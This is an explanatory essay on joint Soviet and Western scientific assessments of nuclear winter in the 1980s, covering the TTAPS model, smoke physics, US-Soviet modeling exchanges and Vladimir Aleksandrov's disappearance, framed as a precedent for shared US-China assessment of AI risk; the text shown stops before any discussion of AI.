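# Joint Soviet and Western assessments of nuclear winter in the 1980s, and what they suggest for AI

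## What is nuclear winter, and why did both superpowers' scientists take it up?

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that could follow a nuclear war if the explosions lit enough fires and the smoke rose high enough to block the sun. Two atmospheric chemists raised the possibility in 1982. Five American scientists estimated its effects in 1983, and climate modelers in Moscow ran their own calculations the same year. An international assessment with Soviet and Western contributors followed in 1985. Scientists and policymakers argued fiercely over the claim for the rest of the decade, as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) recounts.

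Relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad at the time, yet scientists from both countries studied the same catastrophic danger in parallel, and partly together. This unusual case is one of the closer precedents for a shared assessment of catastrophic risk from AI by rivals such as the United States and China.

### From explosion to failed harvest

A nuclear winter study starts with a war scenario, which lists the weapons assumed to explode, their yields and their targets. Analysts use this list to estimate the smoke. They give yields in megatons (MT), each equal to the energy of a million tons of TNT. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article by the astronomer Carl Sagan in the journal Foreign Affairs, puts the yield of the Hiroshima bomb at about 0.012 MT and that of a typical thermonuclear warhead of 1983 at about 0.5 MT. The United States and the Soviet Union together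 held close to 50,000 weapons, with a total yield near 15,000 MT.

Where a weapon goes off matters as much as its size. An explosion at ground level, the kind that planners wanted against missile silos, throws fine dust into the upper atmosphere. An explosion in the air above a city sends out a flash of heat that starts fires over a wide area, and a fairly small weapon is enough. The firestorm that destroyed much of Hamburg in 1943 covered 12 square kilometers. One strategic warhead could ignite a city of several hundred, according to SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, the physical half of the 1985 assessment. (SCOPE is the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, a body of the International Council of Scientific Unions.)

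When these fires smolder, they give off a lot of whitish or gray smoke, which mostly scatters light. Flaming fires give off less smoke, but it is black with soot, which absorbs light, and intense flames can carry it 5 to 10 kilometers up. These distinctions come from *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, a review from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Studies measure the smoke in teragrams (Tg), or millions of metric tons.

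The height of the smoke matters for two reasons. There is less rain at high altitude to wash the smoke out. Smoke at that height also lies above most of the water vapor and carbon dioxide that normally keep the surface warm, so the heat it absorbs from sunlight escapes to space more easily and does little to warm the ground.

The amount of sunlight that reaches the ground depends on the smoke layer's optical depth, a measure of how strongly the layer dims a beam of light. At an optical depth of $\tau$, the fraction of a vertical beam that comes straight through is $e^{-\tau}$, which is 37 percent when $\tau$ is 1, 14 percent when it is 2 and 5 percent when it is 3. These figures are only guides to how dark it would get, because some scattered light also reaches the ground and light from a low sun has to cross more smoke. Land deprived of sunlight keeps radiating heat and cools within days.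 The sea stores so much heat that it would cool by a few degrees at most, which is why the calculations put the worst cold in the middle of continents.

The smoke can also keep itself in the air longer. Sunlight warms the smoky air while the ground beneath it cools, and warm air above cold air stops the vertical mixing that makes clouds and rain. With less rain, less smoke comes down. Sagan's group had left this effect out, and he gave it as one reason the cold might last longer than they had calculated.

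Finally, the cooling would reduce food production. Sagan estimated that the Tambora eruption of 1815 cooled the globe by about 1°C on average, and hard freezes the next year gave Europe and America their "year without a summer". Another 1°C of cooling would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, he wrote, and a drop of 12 to 15°C would end American wheat and corn production even if every tractor still ran. People in countries far from the fighting could starve even if their own weather didn't change, because so many of those countries imported grain. Japan, for example, bought 75 percent of its food abroad.

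### How attention moved to smoke

For most of the nuclear age, radioactive fallout was the only effect anyone expected far from the explosions. A 15 MT American test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 dropped potentially lethal fallout well downwind and irradiated Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen. According to *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, scientists at Livermore and elsewhere realized in the early 1970s that a nuclear fireball makes nitrogen oxides, which could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. A 1975 National Academy of Sciences study estimated that a 10,000 MT war would remove half the ozone over wide areas for a year or more. The study also compared the dust from such a war with that from large volcanic eruptions and concluded that the climate would not change much.

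Nobody had calculated how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the climate. There seemed to be no reason to, since the nuclear powers had exploded hundreds of megatons in atmospheric tests without any visible effect on it. Sagan argued that this was because the tests were spread over many years and took place over desert scrub, coral atolls and tundra, where they set no fires.

In 1982 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sponsored a new inquiry into the consequences of nuclear war for its journal Ambio. It asked the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks to review the effects on the atmosphere. The editors' advisers supplied a war scenario with nearly 15,000 warheads totaling about 5,750 megatons, in which some 5,000 of the warheads fell on about 1,100 cities. Crutzen and Birks set out to update the work on ozone and nitrogen oxides. While doing so, they realized that burning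 forests, cities, and oil and gas supplies would produce enormous amounts of smoke. They estimated the quantity from forest fires only, and they described the effect on climate without calculating it.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan were already reworking the 1975 study when they heard of this. According to the magazine Physics Today, all five had experience with asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms, all of which darken a planet's sky with particles. The group had tested its methods on volcanoes. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, published in the Sunday magazine Parade, that the cooling they calculated after large eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. They then added smoke to the model. The result became known as TTAPS, from the authors' initials, and Turco supplied the phrase "nuclear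 winter".

### The TTAPS scenarios

*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) used three models. The first estimated how much smoke and dust a given war scenario would produce. The second tracked the particles as they stuck together, sank and rained out. The third calculated how much sunlight and heat would pass through the air at each height, and therefore how warm the ground would be.

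This last model was one-dimensional. It represented a single column of air, and TTAPS treated the smoke as if it had spread at once and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere. The model had no winds, no seasons, and no coasts where sea air could warm the land. Simulating those takes a general circulation model, a computer model that calculates winds, temperature and moisture over a three-dimensional grid of the atmosphere. Such models were slow and expensive in 1983, and TTAPS did not use one.

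The group ran several dozen scenarios. Sagan chose five of them to show the range:

| Case | Total yield | Explosions | Share of yield on cities and industry | Main source of smoke or dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | 5,000 MT | 10,400 | 20% | Fires in city centers, suburbs and countryside, plus dust |
| 11, military targets only | 3,000 MT | 2,250 | 0% | No fires at all; 25,000 tons of fine dust per megaton |
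| 14, cities only | 100 MT | 1,000 | 100% | Fires in city centers |
| 16, military targets, "severe" | 5,000 MT | 700 | 0% | No fires at all; 150,000 tons of fine dust per megaton |
| 17, all targets, "severe" | 10,000 MT | 16,160 | 15% | Fires, plus dust at the higher rate |

In the TTAPS baseline war, 12,000 square kilometers of city center burned. The fires consumed 10 grams of fuel per square centimeter, and 1.1 percent of it rose as smoke, or about 13 Tg. Another 230,000 square kilometers of suburbs burned, with 1.5 grams of fuel consumed per square centimeter and 3.6 percent of it rising as smoke. On these assumptions, the suburbs produced about 124 Tg, far more than the city centers. The Livermore review put the baseline total at over 200 Tg, so burning forests and other fires must account for most of the remainder.

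For wars of several thousand megatons, the abstract of *Nuclear winter* gives light levels of a few percent of normal and land temperatures of −15 to −25°C. Readers have often mistaken these temperatures for the size of the drop, which was about 35°C in the baseline case. That drop implies a starting temperature near 10°C, which is an average for the whole year and much colder than a summer day in Kansas or Ukraine. In 1990, *Climate and Smoke*, by the same five scientists, described the 1983 result as an average cooling of 10 to 25°C over land, with 30 to 35°C in the continental interiors.

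The surprising result was Case 14, in which a war with one-fiftieth of the baseline yield produced the same kind of disaster. In this case, 1,000 warheads of 0.1 MT each exploded over the centers of 100 cities in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. Together they carried 0.8 percent of the world's strategic megatonnage. The model gave an average optical depth above 2 for weeks, and Turco and colleagues wrote that land temperatures would stay below freezing for months, even in summer.

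The group inferred from this that more smoke would make little difference up to a threshold, above which the effects would quickly become severe. Sagan called the threshold "very rough" and placed it at a few hundred explosions over cities, or about 100 Tg of smoke released more or less at once.

Some arithmetic shows why a threshold is plausible. Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, 100 Tg of smoke amounts to about 0.4 grams above each square meter of ground. If a gram of sooty smoke blocks as much light as an opaque sheet of 5 square meters, a reasonable round figure, the optical depth is about 2. With 50 Tg it is 1, and more than a third of the direct beam gets through. With 300 Tg it is 6, and practically none gets through, so adding smoke blocks little more light. The Livermore scientists set similar limits. They expected mainly regional cooling below about 50 Tg, and above about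 300 Tg they expected more smoke to prolong the cold without deepening it much. "Threshold" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the effect grows steeply between these limits and changes fairly little outside them. The 100 Tg figure falls within the steep range.

For Case 14, the group assumed that 3.3 percent of the burned fuel would rise as smoke, three times the 1.1 percent it assumed for city centers in the baseline. Each square kilometer of burning city center would then yield about 3,300 tons of smoke, so producing 100 Tg would require burning about 30,000 square kilometers, or 30 for each of the thousand warheads. At 1.1 percent, it would require burning about 90,000. Sagan labeled Case 14 "nominal", his term for the most probable values. It is hard to see how both percentages could be the most probable for the same kind of fire, and the claim that 100 MT might be enough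 depends a good deal on which one is right.

### What the scientists knew and what they had to guess

The physics of light in smoke was the most reliable part of the theory. SCOPE explained that flaming fires make smoke rich in elemental carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly. Any competent group could estimate how dark it would be beneath a given quantity of black smoke at a known height. The volcano tests added some confidence in the method, though volcanic dust absorbs sunlight much less strongly than soot, and those tests covered cooling of only a fraction of a degree.

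Estimates of how much would burn were far weaker. No fire on the expected scale had ever occurred, so every smoke figure was extrapolated from much smaller fires, and SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects* warned that this could cause considerable error. Its own estimate ran from tens of teragrams of smoke to more than a hundred, if a quarter or so of the wood and paper in the cities of Europe, North America and the Soviet Union caught fire. Targeting was also guesswork. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War* found no rationale for the assumption in earlier scenarios that all large cities would be attacked. It also noted that TTAPS had assumed average forest cover around every military target, although most American missile fields lie in farmland or prairie, where there is much less to burn.

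It was also uncertain how much smoke rain would remove. Large fires make their own clouds, and if those clouds rain hard, much of the soot may not travel far. By one estimate that SCOPE cited, between 5 and 10 centimeters of rain may have fallen on parts of Hiroshima within three hours of the bombing. A 1985 report from the National Academies acknowledged that global models could not yet represent in any detail the cloud processes that remove most smoke, so the models could overestimate or underestimate the removal. TTAPS assumed that rain would remove smoke throughout the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather happens. Sagan thought this overstated the removal, because the upper troposphere might be very dry.

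The one-dimensional model had a more predictable bias. It overestimated the average cooling because it left out the ocean air that would warm the land. Sagan himself estimated that winds might cut the temperature drop by about 30 percent, for example from 40°C to 30°C, and later models reduced it further.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still finds uncertainty at every step from the war scenario to the harvest, with the total always growing from one step to the next. In 1983, the plausible smoke estimates covered the range from about 50 to 300 Tg, where the climate was most sensitive to the amount of smoke. Scientists could therefore accept all the physics and still disagree about whether a given war would bring a bad season or a catastrophe.

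### The setting in 1983

The idea reached the public in 1983, a year of high tension between the superpowers. In March President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop ground- and space-based defenses against ballistic missiles, and Soviet leaders denounced it as an attempt to escape retaliation. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Part of the Soviet forces went on alert, and historians still argue about how seriously Moscow feared a real attack. Later that month the first American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany to counter the Soviet SS-20, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles.

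In the United States, the nuclear freeze movement wanted both powers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. It had filled Central Park in June 1982 and won a vote in the House of Representatives the following May. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, pointed out that the movement took up nuclear winter, which suited its case very well. The timing of the publicity added to suspicion of the findings. Almost 100 scientists had reviewed them at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, but the Parade article and a large public conference in Washington came at the turn of October and November, some seven weeks before the paper appeared in *Science* on December 23. Sagan also immediately argued that the two powers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size, below the level that could set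 off the catastrophe. There were about 18,000 strategic warheads, and the threshold was a few hundred explosions, so anyone who accepted the threshold was accepting an argument for very deep cuts.

American scientists took up the subject for different reasons. The TTAPS group already had the right models. Livermore had studied the global effects of nuclear war for more than 25 years, and it began exploratory studies of the smoke problem in early 1983, before the public argument began.

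On the Soviet side, the Computing Center of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow was among the groups that set out that year to improve on TTAPS with a more realistic climate model. The work also had a political sponsor, a new Committee of Soviet Scientists, which was led by senior civilian scientists and was looking for contacts with Western organizations interested in arms control. The Federation of American Scientists told its members that a paper on the climatic consequences of nuclear war was one of the first two pieces of technical work completed under the committee's auspices. Climate was probably a convenient subject for such contacts. The calculations used assumed yields and published physics, so neither side had to disclose anything about its weapons to take part.

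## How did American and Soviet modelers work together?

Climate modelers already had the contacts that the Committee of Soviet Scientists was looking for. Americans and Russians had visited each other's laboratories since the 1970s, so they knew each other when they took up the smoke problem in 1983. Over the next two years they met every few months and traded drafts, results and criticism. But when American scientists asked for Soviet measurements of smoke and of debris from nuclear tests, they got almost none.

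Two writers supply most of the detail. Leon Goure, an analyst at a defense contractor, followed the Soviet work for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, set out to judge whether the Soviet scientists were serious, and he doubted it. He got many of his Soviet papers from Americans who took part in the exchanges, so his lists of who came and what they presented are probably sound. His readings of Soviet motives need more caution. The journalist Andrew Revkin was more interested in the people. Revkin (1986), in *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov*, drew on interviews with more than 20 American colleagues of the main Soviet go-between. From these two accounts the main encounters run as follows:

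| Date | Meeting or visit | Organizer or basis |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 1978 | Aleksandrov at Oregon State University and in Boulder, Colorado | US-Soviet environmental agreement |
| 1980 | Aleksandrov at Oregon State, about six months | Invitation from the modeler Larry Gates |
| April 1983 | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Closed scientific review of TTAPS |
| August 1983 | Erice, Sicily | International Seminar on Nuclear War |
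| October 31 to November 1, 1983 | Washington, with a television link to Moscow | Public conference, "The World After Nuclear War" |
| December 8, 1983 | US Senate | Forum sponsored by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield |
| March and May 1984 | Tallinn, then Leningrad | Scientific conference, then a SCOPE workshop |
| August 13 to 17, 1984 | Moscow | Agreement signed at Erice in 1983 |
| August 19 to 24, 1984 | Erice | International Seminar on Nuclear War |
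| January 28 to 30, 1985 | Boston | US-Soviet working group |

### A Soviet modeler in Colorado

Vladimir Aleksandrov was a Ukrainian-born physicist who had worked on plasmas before he turned to climate. By 1972 he had a powerful patron in Nikita Moiseyev, deputy director of the Computing Center in Moscow. Moiseyev wanted to build a computer model of the whole living environment and gave Aleksandrov the climate part. At a conference in Tashkent in 1977, Aleksandrov introduced himself to Larry Gates of Oregon State, who said he would welcome a visit.

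He came the following May, under a bilateral agreement on environmental research (probably the one the two governments signed in 1972). He spent two weeks at Oregon State studying a fairly simple model of the global atmosphere, then seven months at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder.

NCAR owned a Cray-1A, one of the fastest computers in the world. According to UCAR, the university consortium that runs NCAR, the center had become the machine's first official customer only a year earlier. An atmospheric model run that took 48 hours on the BESM-6, Aleksandrov's usual computer in Moscow, took six minutes on the Cray. A programmer at NCAR told Revkin that Aleksandrov used more than 120 hours of computer time there. At the same ratio of speeds, that work would have taken the BESM-6 more than six years.

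On his second long visit, in 1980, Aleksandrov stayed at Oregon State and sent his programs to NCAR, where the staff ran them and returned the results. Revkin reports that he never used a supercomputer again. Crutzen and Birks did not raise the smoke problem until 1982, and Goure records that Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov ran their 1983 simulation on the BESM-6. The Cray gave Aleksandrov experience with climate models but did not produce the Soviet nuclear winter results. Later accounts blur this point. The Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016), for instance, says he studied nuclear winter on American supercomputers.

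The atmospheric part of the Computing Center's model came from a two-level model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had developed in the United States by 1971. During the 1970s, the Soviet group joined it to a model of the upper ocean to study the greenhouse effect and other changes in climate.

The modelers also became friends during these visits. Aleksandrov lived with the family of the Oregon State modeler Michael Schlesinger and played Santa Claus at the local nursery school. Gates recalled that when Americans came to Moscow, the official welcomes at the Computing Center were stiff, and the real conversation happened over dinner at Aleksandrov's apartment with a dozen of his coworkers. Michael MacCracken, a climate modeler at Livermore who also hosted Aleksandrov, told the Pulitzer Center that the whole idea of the exchanges was for people to understand each other's culture. These friendships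 mattered later, when the Americans had to tell Aleksandrov that some of his results were badly wrong.

### Drafts and an agreement, 1983

Aleksandrov attended the closed review of TTAPS in Cambridge in April 1983 and had a draft of the study by then. He later defended his choice of a 10,000-megaton war by pointing out that an early TTAPS draft had used it as the basic case, so he must have begun from that draft.

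In May, more than 500 Soviet scientists met in Moscow to discuss the danger of nuclear war, but Aleksandrov did not speak at the meeting. Georgiy Golitsyn of the Institute of Atmospheric Physics told them that estimating the total effect would require circulation models that could handle the changed atmosphere, and that no such models existed anywhere. Goure (1985) reproduces the passage in *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*. Aleksandrov presented such a model in August. He could do it in a few months because he already had a working climate model and took the smoke figures from Western papers.

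He presented it at Erice, a hilltop town in Sicily where scientists and politicians met every year to discuss nuclear war. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and chairman of the Committee of Soviet Scientists, flew in with him and three other Russians. During the session Velikhov signed an agreement with Edward Teller and Antonino Zichichi, who directed the center that hosted the seminar. The three agreed to share updated assessments of nuclear winter and to collaborate on simulations and on evaluating the global consequences of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

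Teller was an odd partner. He had co-founded Livermore and helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and he became one of the best-known American doubters of nuclear winter. But his signature had a practical advantage, because Livermore had its own climate modelers and could send them. Goure describes this as an agreement between American and Soviet scientists, and mentions no money, deadline or duty to hand over data.

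Some 500 people came to the Washington conference that autumn, and a television link let selected scientists there talk with colleagues in Moscow. Sagan used the occasion to ask the Soviet side for three kinds of information:

- the sizes of the particles in the debris from Soviet atmospheric nuclear tests before 1963;
- the particle sizes and the absorption coefficient of smoke from large fires in the Soviet Union;
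- the nuclear war scenarios that Soviet scientists thought likely.

There were good reasons to want this information. Particle size affects how long dust and smoke stay in the air and how they scatter light. The absorption coefficient measures how much light a gram of smoke absorbs, and any estimate of how dark it would get depends on it. The scenarios would have shown whether a Soviet expert expected the same cities to burn.

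Five weeks later Velikhov, Aleksandrov and the physicist Sergey Kapitsa appeared at the Senate forum, a public hearing. There is no sign that the two sides exchanged new data there. Velikhov told the audience that Soviet and American estimates showed 100 MT could cause a nuclear winter. Aleksandrov and Moiseyev later wrote that they had run the 100 MT case only after the Washington conference, so either they had finished it within five weeks or Velikhov was relying on TTAPS for that figure. Kapitsa said the Washington conference had shown "a general agreement on all the main points". The TTAPS paper did not appear in *Science* for another two weeks, so most scientists could not yet have checked the American results.

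In January 1984 Aleksandrov spent three days at the Vatican with Sagan and 16 other scientists, drafting a report on nuclear winter for the Pope. In March he returned to Washington for a National Academy of Sciences meeting, then went on to Livermore with MacCracken. Western scientists had expected the Leningrad workshop in May to provide results from Soviet fire experiments, but it did not. In September Richard Turco, TTAPS's lead author, complained that "no substantial physical data" had come from the Soviet side in the eight months after the Washington conference.

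### Five days in Moscow

Moiseyev hosted the Moscow meeting of August 1984, the main product of the Erice agreement. Joseph Knox, Frederick Luther, MacCracken and Joyce Penner came from Livermore, and W. Parker from the fire research laboratory of the National Bureau of Standards. They met with 27 Soviet scientists from the Computing Center, other institutes of the Academy and the state weather service. Many of these scientists had probably never discussed nuclear winter with an American before.

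MacCracken remembers a Soviet scientist rushing into his room during a visit for a nuclear winter conference with the news that Reagan had announced he was launching missiles at Russia. Reagan had been joking into a live microphone. He made the joke on August 11, two days before the Moscow meeting opened, so MacCracken was almost certainly visiting for that meeting.

The program listed two Soviet papers on large fires, one on the motion of air and gases in them and one on the theory of mass fires. The Americans had brought a fire specialist, and fires were the weakest part of everyone's estimates. The hosts canceled both papers, presumably because the speakers could not come. Moiseyev explained instead that the Computing Center had held seminars on mass fires, found them very hard to model because so many processes interact, and decided to put the work off.

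The Soviet side had more to offer on climate. Stenchikov presented new simulations in which winds moved the smoke, which earlier runs had held in place. Goure, who conceded very little to Soviet science, acknowledged that this put the simulation ahead of similar American ones. Golitsyn's institute contributed two papers. One estimated that smoke trapped near the ground would take about 13 days to fill the normal depth of the troposphere. The other argued that a layer of warm smoke above cold ground would make the air so stable that weather disturbances would essentially cease. Both papers used TTAPS assumptions about how the smoke would spread, so their results rested partly on American premises.

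Kirill Kondratyev of the Institute of Lake Studies brought observations, although not the ones Sagan had asked for. His group had studied temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere from the late 1950s to the end of 1963, the period of heavy atmospheric testing. After allowing for other influences, it attributed a cooling of 0.3°C to the tests. Kondratyev scaled this up to a 10,000 MT war and predicted a cooling of 10°C from nitrogen dioxide alone. That is about 33 times the cooling attributed to the tests, which is what simple proportion would give if they had totaled around 300 MT. There is no good reason to expect the effect to stay proportional over such a range, and it would be hard to distinguish 0.3°C with confidence from natural variation over a few years.

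Kondratyev's other points were more useful. Members of the TTAPS group had estimated that the meteorite that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 destroyed 30 percent of the ozone layer, but his group put the loss at 5 percent. He also reported that satellites and atmospheric probes seldom found pollution above the natural cloud layer, which suggested that clouds clean the air efficiently. If clouds remove smoke in the same way, less of it would stay in the air to cool the ground.

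Mikhail Budyko, probably the best-known Soviet climatologist, questioned the whole procedure. He wanted more research before anybody treated the projections as final. Small differences in how models represent a process could lead to very large differences in the result, he said, and there had been too much duplication in the work so far. He proposed three ways of checking the models against the real world:

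- the seasonal differences in climate records;
- the climate changes of the past hundred years;
- the mass extinctions of prehistoric times.

The seasons seem the most promising of the three, because every winter shows how fast a continent cools when it gets less sunlight. Budyko's complaint about duplication applied most to his hosts, because most of their methods came from American work.

Moiseyev held nearly the opposite view. He told the meeting that his center had done "collaborative calculations" with Sagan and with Stephen Schneider of NCAR, and he considered the result essentially right. According to the record, each group ran its own model and they compared results, which is probably what he meant. He thought it was time to move on to other problems. Kapitsa asked the group, which included four scientists from a weapons laboratory, how and when they should take the message to the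 peoples of the world. A month earlier, in the newspaper Izvestiya, he and a colleague had accused American weapon builders of casting doubt on the findings to please aggressive politicians. According to Goure, the meeting brought out more disagreement than agreement between the two sides.

Aleksandrov went directly to Erice, where he presented the runs with moving smoke and the 100 MT case. He ended by listing what still needed research: large fires, the soot they emit, how that soot behaves in the air, and how the atmosphere removes it. The canceled session in Moscow had been about large fires.

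### Boston, and why the data never came

The Soviet delegation that came to Boston in January 1985 was quite different. It included people from the state weather service, the Main Geophysical Observatory in Leningrad, the Institute of Atmospheric Physics and the Institute of Geography. Goure lists nobody from the Computing Center, although Aleksandrov was traveling in the United States that month.

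These visitors spoke candidly about Soviet research on nuclear winter. They did not know who would take charge of further work. Velikhov had overall control but had provided no new funding, which was holding up the program. Field experiments with fires were dormant, though some laboratory work might go ahead. The Institute of Atmospheric Physics was doing a little work to measure the size of smoke particles, how they affect light and how easily rain removes them. The Americans concluded that several senior scientists and institutes were competing to become the main contact for foreigners.

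One Soviet scientist also said that military representatives at one of the institutes thought someone should model smaller nuclear exchanges, to see whether the effects might be only regional. This was an unusual thing to tell Americans, because official Soviet spokesmen were saying that any use of nuclear weapons was likely to bring on a global winter. It is a single secondhand remark, but it came up in the working group and had not come up at the public conferences.

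The Boston visitors' remarks help explain the silence about Sagan's requests. Secrecy is enough to explain it for the war scenarios. Goure had no doubt that Soviet planners studied such scenarios and kept them from civilian scientists, who had to borrow Western ones. The American modelers were not working from official war plans either. The military probably also kept the particle data from nuclear tests secret, although nobody seems to have said so.

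For smoke, the simpler explanation is that hardly any measurements existed. At a SCOPE workshop in Paris in October 1984, Moiseyev said that Soviet scientists could not afford experiments with large fires, and that any test would probably cover no more than 100 by 100 meters of forest. During a big Siberian fire that year, they had found soot 5 to 6 kilometers up, and he claimed that rain had not washed it out. Nobody had measured the optical properties of that smoke, which Sagan had wanted to know. Moiseyev also said that work on a model of large fires was under way but would take several years. Two months earlier, he had told the Americans that his center was deferring that work.

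Goure thought the Soviet scientists could at least have studied the Siberian fires of 1915. That summer, smoke from burning forest and peat covered about 6.8 million square kilometers and cut average August sunlight in Siberia by 35 percent. Crops suffered, but average temperatures apparently changed little. The fires would have been worth studying, but only as a limited test of the theory, because burning peat mostly smolders and much of the smoke was probably far paler than a burning city's.

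Criticism from Western scientists slowly had some effect. They told Aleksandrov repeatedly that he had made the smoke absorb far too much sunlight, but he kept presenting the old results in public through 1984. "We were working him over pretty hard in private," an atmospheric scientist at NCAR told Revkin, adding that Aleksandrov "was beginning to come down". Stenchikov and an East German colleague, Peter Carl, published a corrected figure in the second half of 1985. This did not require anyone to share secrets, because the Americans knew enough about the Soviet calculation to find the mistake and were familiar enough with Aleksandrov to keep raising it.

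### Supercomputers and security fears

Both governments kept watch on the scientists. The FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon regularly questioned Aleksandrov's American colleagues about his work and movements. MacCracken once gave a brunch at home so that Aleksandrov could meet some local clergy, and then read about a "secret talk" in his hometown newspaper. When MacCracken visited Moscow three months later, Aleksandrov introduced him to an "Uncle Yuri", presumably from the KGB, who wanted to hear his version of the event.

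The Pentagon worried most about the Cray, which could do about 30 trillion calculations in 120 hours, enough for serious work on code breaking or bomb design. NCAR's scientists replied that they had supervised Aleksandrov throughout and had seen him run only a primitive model of the atmosphere. None of the colleagues Revkin interviewed knew of anything illegal or covert, but they assumed he reported to the Soviet authorities on what he saw, as every Soviet visitor did.

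Aleksandrov faced his first formal restriction about four years after he last used a Cray. When he traveled to the United States in January 1985, the American embassy in Moscow wrote on his visa that he was "not permitted direct or indirect access to supercomputers". A State Department spokesman told Revkin that no Soviet scientist had received this condition before. Aleksandrov joked about it, and at Livermore he reportedly boasted that he could get onto a Cray whenever he liked. Word of this reached Washington and was badly received.

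Revkin gives two more pieces of evidence that Aleksandrov was in trouble there, but both are weak. Two scientists had heard from a government source that somebody in Moscow had tried to log onto Livermore's Cray by telephone in February 1985, but nobody at the laboratory could confirm it. Around April 4, a State Department official told the American Geophysical Union that Aleksandrov would have great difficulty getting another visa. By then he had been missing for four days and FBI agents were asking his friends whether he might defect, which the official may have known.

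The Pentagon also campaigned to keep all Soviet-bloc visitors off supercomputers. Revkin, who described the campaign as still in progress in July 1986, dates its start to about the time of Aleksandrov's disappearance. The Pulitzer Center says the Reagan administration sought new restrictions in 1986. The two dates are compatible if the visa condition of January 1985 applied to one man and the wider policy followed over the next year or so.

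The historian Giulia Rispoli goes further. According to *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions*, a 2019 il manifesto article about her research, the two governments broke up the collaboration because it threatened to get out of hand. The visa condition and the Pentagon's hostility support part of this, but the meetings continued. American and Soviet scientists met in Moscow for a SCOPE workshop as late as March 1988, and several people from the 1984 meeting attended.

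### Aleksandrov's disappearance

At the end of March 1985 Aleksandrov flew to Spain to speak at a conference of local authorities that had declared themselves nuclear-free zones. At the time, his wife was seriously ill, he faced an examination for a senior Soviet doctorate with little new research to show, and on March 1 the Pentagon had published a report attacking his work. American friends who had seen him in February had noticed nothing wrong.

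The published dates conflict. The Pulitzer Center puts Alexandrov's talk in Córdoba on March 31. Revkin's day-by-day account, which relies heavily on a conference organizer, puts his arrival in Madrid on Friday, March 29, and his talk on the next morning. The drive back to Madrid would then have been on Palm Sunday, March 31. Revkin's dates fit together and are probably right. Some of Alexandrov's colleagues later said he disappeared on April 1, but nobody reported seeing him after the night of March 31.

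After arriving in Madrid, he spent about half an hour at the Soviet embassy, then asked his driver to take him to a bar. He was drunk for much of the weekend, which astonished the Americans who knew him. On Sunday evening, Córdoba's city hall had two drivers take him back to the embassy.

The evidence from this point on is poor. Margarita Ruiz Schrader, the conference organizer, first told Revkin's magazine that Aleksandrov had tried to get out of the moving car and had then run from the embassy until an official caught him. In later interviews she said he had walked, and the official had persuaded him to come back. She was repeating what the drivers had told her, and she would not say how to reach them. Staff at a nearby hotel said an embassy official had dropped him there and he went out about 11 p.m. An attendant at the bingo hall next door reported turning him away very late that night.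 Soviet visitors often stayed at the hotel, and several of Revkin's American sources distrusted these accounts.

The embassy made an informal inquiry with the Spanish police soon afterward. It did not formally request a search until July 17, 108 days after Aleksandrov vanished and shortly after newspapers reported the story. In October a columnist in the Washington Times, citing anonymous intelligence sources, wrote that he had defected and was talking to the CIA. His closest American friends thought defection the least likely explanation, because he was devoted to his family and to Russia. Others suspected Soviet agents, a random crime or a breakdown. Nobody has found a body, and Rispoli told il manifesto that there is "no concrete evidence against the CIA or the KGB".

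His American colleagues learned of the disappearance on May 3, when his wife telephoned one of them from Moscow. They agreed to keep it quiet in case he had defected or was in hiding. The journal Nature broke the news in July. Neither his colleagues nor their scientific societies made a formal appeal to find him. Some of the colleagues told Revkin they feared an appeal might harm the exchanges.

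## Did the Soviet calculations independently confirm the American ones?

Only in part. By the end of 1983, scientists in both countries were saying that Soviet and American groups had separately reached the same result. Sagan, as Goure points out, used his Foreign Affairs article to thank Soviet colleagues for "organizing independent confirmation" of the danger. Tarko, in *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*, recalls Senator Edward Kennedy saying that independent calculations gave more confidence in the result. (Alexander Tarko built ecological models at the Computing Center in Moscow.)

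Kennedy was right in principle, because agreement between two studies strengthens a finding if they do not share the inputs or methods on which it depends. The Soviet modelers used a different kind of climate model from TTAPS, which made their result useful. But they took the war scenario and the smoke estimates from Western papers, and they misread one of the most important numbers.

### A coarse atmosphere and a changing ocean

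Aleksandrov told Goure in August 1983 that his laboratory had about 20 mathematicians and computer scientists and no meteorologists. The atmospheric half of the laboratory's climate model was a version of the American Mintz-Arakawa model that Larry Gates and three colleagues had documented for the Rand Corporation in 1971.

The grid was very coarse, with cells measuring 12 degrees of latitude by 15 degrees of longitude. This divided the globe's atmosphere into about 360 columns, each with two layers between the ground and a height of about 12 kilometers. At the latitude of France, a single cell covers nearly three times the country's area. Such a model could provide little information about the weather in a particular country, although Soviet authors did publish maps of the cooling.

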